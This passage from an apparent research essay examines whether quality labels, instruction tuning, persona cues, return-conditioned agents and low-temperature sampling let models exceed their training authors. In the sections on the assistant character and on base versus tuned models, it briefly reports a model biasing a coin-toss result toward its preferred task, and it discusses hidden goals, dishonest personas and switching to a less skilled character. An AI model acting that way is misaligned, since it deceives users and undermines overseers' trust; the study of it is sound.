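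The labels may have had little effect because the dataset already excluded every page scoring below 3, leaving only three grades of fairly good text. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used scores in tenths of a point instead. Its model needed 60 billion training tokens to match the performance an ordinary model reached after 100 billion. The paper tested the model with an empty label, though, so the result shows that the labels helped it learn but doesn't show whether asking for high quality improves its output.

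Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains in *Introspective X Training*. They had a language model rate each document on writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, and converted the combined rating into one of five labels from "low" to "high". They then trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, labelling only the documents from its main maths and code collections. The model averaged 48.7 percent over eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 percent for a model trained on the same text without labels. With labels, the GSM8K score rose from 35.8 to 50.2 percent and the HumanEval score from 32.8 to 37.7 percent.

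The test prompts for both models could include the same labels, so the difference comes from training, not prompt wording. In further experiments, the model trained with labels did about as well as the ordinary one when the prompt had no label. It seems to have learned roughly the same things, and the label then led it to produce its better work.

The advantage shrank when the text was already good. On three carefully selected collections of example conversations for later training, labels raised the average by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. This supports the explanation for the weak results on filtered web pages. More training doesn't always make labels useful. For a larger model that had already seen 18 trillion tokens, training on labelled code raised the HumanEval score by 10.3 points more than ordinary training did, but the score on another programming test, MBPP, was 4.7 points lower. These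 results don't show whether a user could get work better than any of the labelled text by asking for it.

### A competent assistant as the default

Instruction training raises the quality of a model's work even when the prompt has no quality label. The model learns from example conversations and can also go through reinforcement training, in which people, another model or automatic tests decide which of its replies to reward. Afterwards, the model no longer answers a neutral chat question as an average internet page would, because it replies as a character that training has made helpful and accurate.

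Marks and colleagues describe a common view among developers that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already had. For example, a base model was trained on both good and bad programs and can write good ones, but it often doesn't, because good code isn't always the most likely continuation. In the strictest version of this view, post-training only updates the model's estimate of who the assistant is, just as a bug in a file updates its estimate of who wrote the file.

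If ten clean functions in training shifted the model exactly as ten clean functions in a file do, the assistant in the earlier bug example would start every conversation with a 0.3 percent chance of being careless, instead of 20 percent, and an expected bug rate of 5.1 percent, instead of 12. After it wrote one buggy function, its expected bug rate would be 5.7 percent, compared with 28 percent without the ten clean functions. After three in a row, it would be about 25 percent. On this account, instruction training gives the model a better and more stable default, but the default can still shift.

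Some evidence from inside networks supports the idea that training selects a character. Marks and colleagues note that the internal direction separating the assistant from more theatrical roles also exists in the base versions of the same models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. In one study they cite, fewer than 1 percent of a network's internal features were specific to the version with later training.

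Marks and colleagues also raise several objections to their own account. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain abilities that their base versions lacked. Networks can learn superhuman chess from reinforcement alone, without imitating human games. As developers do more reinforcement training, a model's skill may depend less on the people who wrote its original training text. Marks and colleagues expect this to weaken the case for the elicitation view, although they didn't find their account less useful during 2025, when such training increased a great deal.

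Other critics doubt that the character explains everything a chatbot does. An extreme view is that the network has goals of its own and only plays the assistant. A milder view is that training builds a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has learned to imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a dishonest Alice or to switch to Bob for that one topic. A model could switch to a less skilled character in the same way, and its answers would get worse even though neither character had changed. Marks and colleagues think current observations don't settle which view is right, and most of their examples come from Anthropic's own models.

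### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

The obvious test of this account is to give the same competence cues to a base model and to the chatbot made from it, but few published experiments come close. The large persona studies used only chat models. The study by Hu and colleagues is one of these, though it uses "base model" to mean a chat model without a persona prompt.

Jerry Wei and colleagues found that instruction-tuned PaLM followed reversed labels in the prompt less than the base version did. This suggests that instruction training makes a model less likely to imitate wrong work in its prompt, but reversed labels aren't a clear sign of an incompetent author, because a user may reverse them on purpose.

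The evidence on declared cues suggests the opposite. Hu and colleagues ranked their chat models by how thoroughly developers had trained them to follow *system prompts*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Models with more of this training lost more accuracy on MMLU when given a persona, and their refusals of harmful requests increased more when given a safety persona. Instruction training may therefore make a model respond more to what a prompt asks for and less to the quality of the work in it. However, the models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides this training.

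Base models also respond to descriptions of quality. When Cui and colleagues tested an ordinary model trained without labels, its best average was 46.8 percent with the five quality labels and 49.6 percent with short written descriptions of high-quality work. Its HumanEval score rose from 37.2 to 46.0. A model trained on such descriptions averaged 55.7 percent. The ordinary model's gain is larger than most of the accuracy gains from expert personas in chatbots. But a description of good code also works as advice on how to write it, and choosing the best of several descriptions inflates the gain.

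*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B on personality rather than skill. The researchers removed parts of each network to bring out a wealth-seeking character. With one method, the trait score was 66.0 percent in the base model and 70.5 percent in the tuned one. With another, the scores were 64.5 and 65.0 percent. So instruction training didn't make this trait harder to bring out. But a wealth-seeking character needs at least as much skill as a helpful one, so the result can't show whether weak authors became harder to imitate. The steady scores of o3-mini as a simulated pupil can't show this either, because there was no base version to compare them with.

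Any such comparison must also separate the effect of training from the effect of the chat format. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" as plain text, outside a conversation. The model continued the words as part of a data file, much as a base model would, instead of writing a poem. The assistant's default may therefore have little influence on how the model continues a code file that a program sends it as plain text.

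The separation isn't complete. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss that would decide between a task it tends to prefer and a harmful one. In one setup, it gave the result that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. The base version of the model typically gave the two results about equally often. So the assistant's preferences influenced text that wasn't its own, and its competence might do the same. Researchers could test this by giving both versions of a model the tidy and careless files from the bank-balance example, once as plain documents and once as files that a user has pasted into a chat.

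## How far above its authors a model can be prompted

Quality labels and instruction training can get better work from a model than its average author would produce. A prompt for still better work could aim for the level of the *best author*, a *combination* of different authors' strengths, or a level that *no author reached*. For example, a model might learn to program from three people. Ann solves 90 percent of database tasks and 30 percent of graphics tasks, Ben does the reverse, and Carl solves 30 percent of both. On a test with equal numbers of each task, the average author solves 50 percent and the best author, Ann or Ben, solves 60. A model that worked like Ann on databases and like Ben on graphics would solve 90 percent. It would beat every author overall but be no better than Ann on database tasks. A model that solved 99 percent would do better than any author, even in that author's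 stronger area.

The prompt "You are an expert" implies the competence of the best human author, or at most the combined strengths of several, while "Write this better than any human could" implies competence beyond that of any human author.

### What training leaves open

Training adjusts a model to predict existing text. Ann's programs are in that text, so if the model predicts them badly, its loss goes up and training corrects it. There are no programs by an author who solves 99 percent of the tasks, so training can't correct the model's predictions about such an author. In the mixture formula, $p(y \mid x, s)$ could be anything for such a skill level $s$ without changing the loss. The top quality label has the same limit, since it covers only the best text the scorer found.

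A model prompted for more skill than any of its authors had may *level off* at about the level of its best author, *extrapolate* the trend from weak to strong authors past the strongest, or *break down* and do worse than it would have after a more modest request. The chess model Maia-2 levels off by design because its top rating band covers everyone rated 2000 or more, so users can't request a higher one (Jiao et al.).

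### Asking for a score

The clearest experiments use programs that play games or control simulated robots. These programs earn rewards as they act, and the total is their *return*. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer on recordings in which each step has three parts: the return still to come, the state of the game, and the action the player took. The return still to come at step $t$ is

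$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$ and $T$ is the last step. The network learns to predict the action from what comes before it, much as a language model predicts the next token. To use the network, someone enters a desired return in place of the true one. After each action, the software subtracts the reward earned from the target and runs the network again. The target works like a prompt that asks for a level of skill.

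In one test, the player has to pick up a key, cross an empty room and open a door. The recordings came from players that acted at random and succeeded 3.1 percent of the time. After training on 10,000 of these recordings, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 percent of the time when given success as its target. Plain imitation without a target succeeded 1.6 percent of the time. A network that imitated only the successful recordings reached 95.1 percent, so the target helped about as much as discarding the failed recordings, raising the model from the level of the average recording to that of the best ones.

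On the Atari game Seaquest, Decision Transformer could also beat the best game in its training data when given a target above that game's score. Chen and colleagues conclude that it can sometimes extrapolate. But its reported Seaquest score was only 2.5, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100. The training data was also a 1 percent sample of another program's play, and that program may well have reached the same scores in games outside the sample.

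Earlier moves matter as well as the target. When Decision Transformer received only the current step, its score on Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5. This may be because a longer history lets the network identify which player produced the moves, which is the inference the mixture formula describes.

### Targets beyond the recordings

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler network that receives only the current state and the target. They asked both for an expert's return. The table gives some of the scores on a simulated running robot, where 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert:

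| Recordings | RvS | RvS with the fix | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a mediocre player | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| From a player still learning | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 |
| Half mediocre, half expert | 83.4 | 91.1 | 87.2 |

RvS broke down when the recordings contained no expert play, while Decision Transformer levelled off. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer was steady because a transformer can learn to ignore the target. To test this, they merged the target with the state description so the network couldn't separate them. The altered version followed the target closely, but its performance dropped quickly once the target went beyond the recordings.

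Nguyen and colleagues' fix for RvS gives the best recordings more weight in training. It also raises those recordings' targets above the highest return in the data while keeping the recorded actions as the right answer. This second change teaches RvS to level off rather than extrapolate, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether strong performance beyond the data is possible at all.

A chatbot whose accuracy doesn't change after "You are an expert" may likewise be ignoring the prompt. The altered Decision Transformer suggests that even a model that used the prompt might not do better.

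### When a high target works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a network learns if it has unlimited data. Given state $s$ and target $g$, it chooses action $a$ with probability

$$p(a \mid s, g) = p(a \mid s)\, \frac{p(g \mid s, a)}{p(g \mid s)}$$

This is Bayes' rule again. An action becomes more likely if it led to the target more often than other actions did. They then proved that the shortfall between the requested and the achieved return is at most

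$$\epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of recordings that reached the target from the same start, $\epsilon$ is the chance that the world responds unpredictably to an action, and $H$ is the number of steps, each worth at most one point. The target must also fall by the reward earned at each step. If the world is fully predictable and some recordings reached the target, the shortfall is zero. If no recording reached it, $\alpha$ is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee for levels that no player reached.

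The guarantee also weakens quickly when chance plays a part. With ten steps, a target that one recording in a hundred reached, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a surprise at each step, the bound is 10.2 points, more than the maximum score of 10. This is a worst case, but large shortfalls can occur. Suppose a safe action always scores 0.95, and a gamble scores 1 five percent of the time and otherwise nothing. Only gambles produce a 1, so a network given a target of 1 always gambles and averages 0.05. The random players with the key also succeeded by luck, but they were lucky in which actions they chose, and a network can copy those actions.

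*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between the success the target describes and the result the user wants. It argues that when the two match, asking for success improves play cautiously, and the main risk is changing too little. Even then, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the training objective doesn't constrain what happens when the target is far above anything in the data.

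Setting a high target can't reliably make a model combine the strengths of different players either. Suppose some recordings begin well and end badly, while others, from a different start, end well. A good player could join the strong beginning to the strong ending, but no recording from the first start has a high return, so the model has no example linking a high target to that path. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the method can miss the path even with unlimited data. They conclude that the best recordings limit how well the method can perform.

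### Newer agents

Later work has tried to make the achieved return follow the requested one. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) gives the target a more direct influence on the action and reports cutting the gap between requested and achieved returns by 54.9 percent on simulated robots and 34.4 percent on Atari games. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested the same design on simulated robots with a different error measure and found a gap only 13 percent smaller than Decision Transformer's.

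Yang and Zhang's own method trains a second network to estimate the return that follows each action. It penalizes the agent whenever a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimated return. Across nine sets of recordings, the average gap was 9.0 points, compared with 21.4 for Decision Transformer.

The results for the running robot, with recordings from a mediocre player, show which of the three behaviours occurred. Decision Transformer's top score there was 42.6 and the new method's was 65.3. If the targets covered the scale from 0 to 100 evenly, simple behaviours would produce these gaps:

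| Behaviour | Gap |
|---|---|
| Ignores the target and always scores 42.6 | 29.8 |
| Meets targets up to 42.6, then levels off | 25.1 |
| Decision Transformer, as measured | 29.2 |
| Meets targets up to 65.3, then levels off | 11.8 |
| New method, as measured | 12.4 |

Decision Transformer behaved almost as if it had no target. The new method's gap between requested and achieved scores is about what a model would have if it matched each request up to its limit and then stayed there. That limit is well above the level of the recordings, since a network that imitated only the best tenth of them scored 42.9 in tests by Chen and colleagues. But the extra skill came from estimating the value of each action, which lets the agent combine good actions from different recordings. Yang and Zhang's proof guarantees only the best play possible with actions in the data, which means recombining recorded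 actions rather than reaching a new level of skill.

A learned estimate of how good each action is can sometimes take a model beyond the behavior in its training data, but a prompt doesn't give a language model such an estimate. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) includes a toy test in which the training recordings contained no examples of the best action. Decision Transformer had trouble finding that action, but versions that also followed the slope of a learned value estimate could choose actions missing from the recordings.

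### Inflated ratings in chess headers

In chess, a user can directly ask a language model for more skill than its authors had. A game record can open with a header that gives the players' names and ratings, and the user can enter any rating. *Debunking the Chessboard*, a 2023 blog post by Mathieu Acher, lists a "magic prompt with Magnus Carlsen in the headers" among the anecdotes circulating at the time.

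There is little evidence that such headers help. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had a language model continue a game between Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Carlsen, rated 2800, although Kasparov's official rating never went above 2851. Carlini thought the claim mattered "not that much", but he didn't run the comparison. The ChessGPT experiment did vary the rating, and move quality barely changed. Even Karvonen's skill vector, which acts inside the network, helped his model only slightly in normal games.

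The training data may be part of the reason. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI paper according to which GPT-4's original training data included such game records only from players rated 1800 or higher. Such a model was trained on few weak games in the format, so its default play is already fairly strong, and a header could only move it within the range from 1800 to 2800. The moves are also evidence of who is playing, so if the model plays a few mediocre moves under Carlsen's name, the record starts to look like someone else's.

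Other changes to the prompt seem to matter more. Willison also describes experiments in which giving the model three examples of valid moves greatly improved its play, as did having it repeat the whole game before each move. These changes show the model what the answer should look like or help it keep track of the position, without implying a stronger player.

Carlini's header also gives the result of the game, a draw. The result is closer to a target return than the ratings are, and a user could change it to a win for the model's side. Asking for a win would have the gambler's problem, because many real games are won only because the opponent made a mistake. A proper test would vary the ratings and the result separately, include ratings that no player has reached, and play several hundred games with each header.

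### How low temperature removes mistakes

Sampling at a low temperature can also lift a model above its average author. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter chess models on human games, excluding players rated above a cap. The models weren't given the players' ratings. With a cap of 1000 or 1300, they played at about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, better than any player they had learned from. At a temperature of 1, they played no better than the best of those players.

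Zhang and colleagues prove that this has to be so in a simple setting where every author is equally likely to have written each move. At temperature 1, an ideal predictor then scores the average of its authors, so it can't beat the best one, just as the expected bug rate in the earlier example couldn't fall below 5 percent. A lower temperature $\tau$ changes the probabilities to

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

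which makes likely moves more likely and unlikely ones rarer. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the model always plays the move that gets the most votes from its authors.

Suppose every player finds the best move in some position 40 percent of the time. If they otherwise pick one of six poor moves at random, each poor move has a probability of 10 percent. If they all fall for the same trap instead, the trap has a probability of 60 percent. The chance that the model plays the best move is then:

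| Temperature | Mistakes spread over six moves | Everyone makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Voting removes mistakes that people make independently and entrenches the ones they share, such as the myths in TruthfulQA.

Voting also discards what only the best authors know. Suppose 5 percent of players are strong, strong players find a brilliant sacrifice 70 percent of the time, and everyone else plays the same ordinary move. The sacrifice has a probability of only 3.5 percent, so a model at temperature zero never plays it. If something in the prompt raised the weight on strong players to 80 percent, the sacrifice would have a probability of 56 percent, and a model at temperature zero would always play it, doing better than the strong players. In principle, a cue for competence and a low temperature can together produce better play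 than either can alone, provided that the cue shifts the weights that far.

The measurements fit the voting account. For the model with the 1000 cap, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. Moves gained about 2 points of winning chance on average, and some gained more than 5. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding blunders at a few critical moments.

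The model with the 1500 cap didn't beat the players whose games it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues think that stronger players' mistakes are less varied, so voting removes fewer of them. Moves did become less varied as the cap rose, but they could measure this only in positions that many games share, which excludes most of the middlegame. A network of this size may also be unable to play much better than 1500 after such training, since models with caps 300 points apart ended up at about the same level. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages.

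### Combining specialists

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied other ways a model can outperform each of its authors. They trained language models on paragraphs about a fictional world, written by simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts. In the first experiment, 100 experts each got 20 percent of the facts right and made independent errors. At temperature zero, the model got over 80 percent right, because the right answer was usually more common than any particular wrong one.

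Non-experts often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also tested what happens when people write mostly about what they know. On a database question, the model should then expect an answer like Ann's. If she writes 80 percent of the text about databases and Ben and Carl write 10 percent each, the model solves

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

or 78 percent of database tasks, even at temperature 1. With Ben equally dominant in graphics, it solves 78 percent overall, while Ann and Ben each solve 60. If all three wrote equally often about everything, it would solve 50. In the experiment, each expert knew 1 or 10 percent of the facts, and with enough experts who kept mostly to their specialities, the model's accuracy was close to perfect.

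This combination needs no prompt about skill, because the question already indicates who is likely to know the answer. Naming one author could lower the model's score. If a prompt made it write like Ann, for example, it would do worse on graphics, much as personas from the wrong field can lower a chatbot's accuracy.

The last experiment used questions that no single expert could answer, because one expert knew the first half of the answer and another knew the second. One might know which country a person comes from, for example, and the other that country's capital. The model got 34 percent of these right, compared with 20 percent for simple guessing strategies. Varied wording in the training text raised this to 37 percent. Writing out the intermediate fact raised it to more than 60 percent, because each step was then a question that some expert could answer. A prompt that asks for the steps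 may therefore improve answers more than one that claims greater skill. Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, where a model learns to do something that isn't a combination of what its authors knew.

### Past every author

Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. A prompt that claims a superhuman author may not help, because a model that predicts text well may treat the claim as a sign of fiction. Another approach is to generate many answers and keep the ones that pass an outside check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, so that the check rather than the prompt identifies the best work.

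Models now surpass human experts in some areas of mathematics, so a model can evidently reach a level that none of its authors reached. Prompting may not be the cause, because reinforcement training can also produce superhuman skill, as it has in chess. A new theorem doesn't show what the prompt's wording contributed if the model had such training or if a checker picked the proof out of many attempts. To test the effect of prompting, researchers would have to take a model trained only to predict human text and give it problems that its authors couldn't solve, with and without a claim of superhuman skill in the prompt, keeping the number of attempts and the checker the same.
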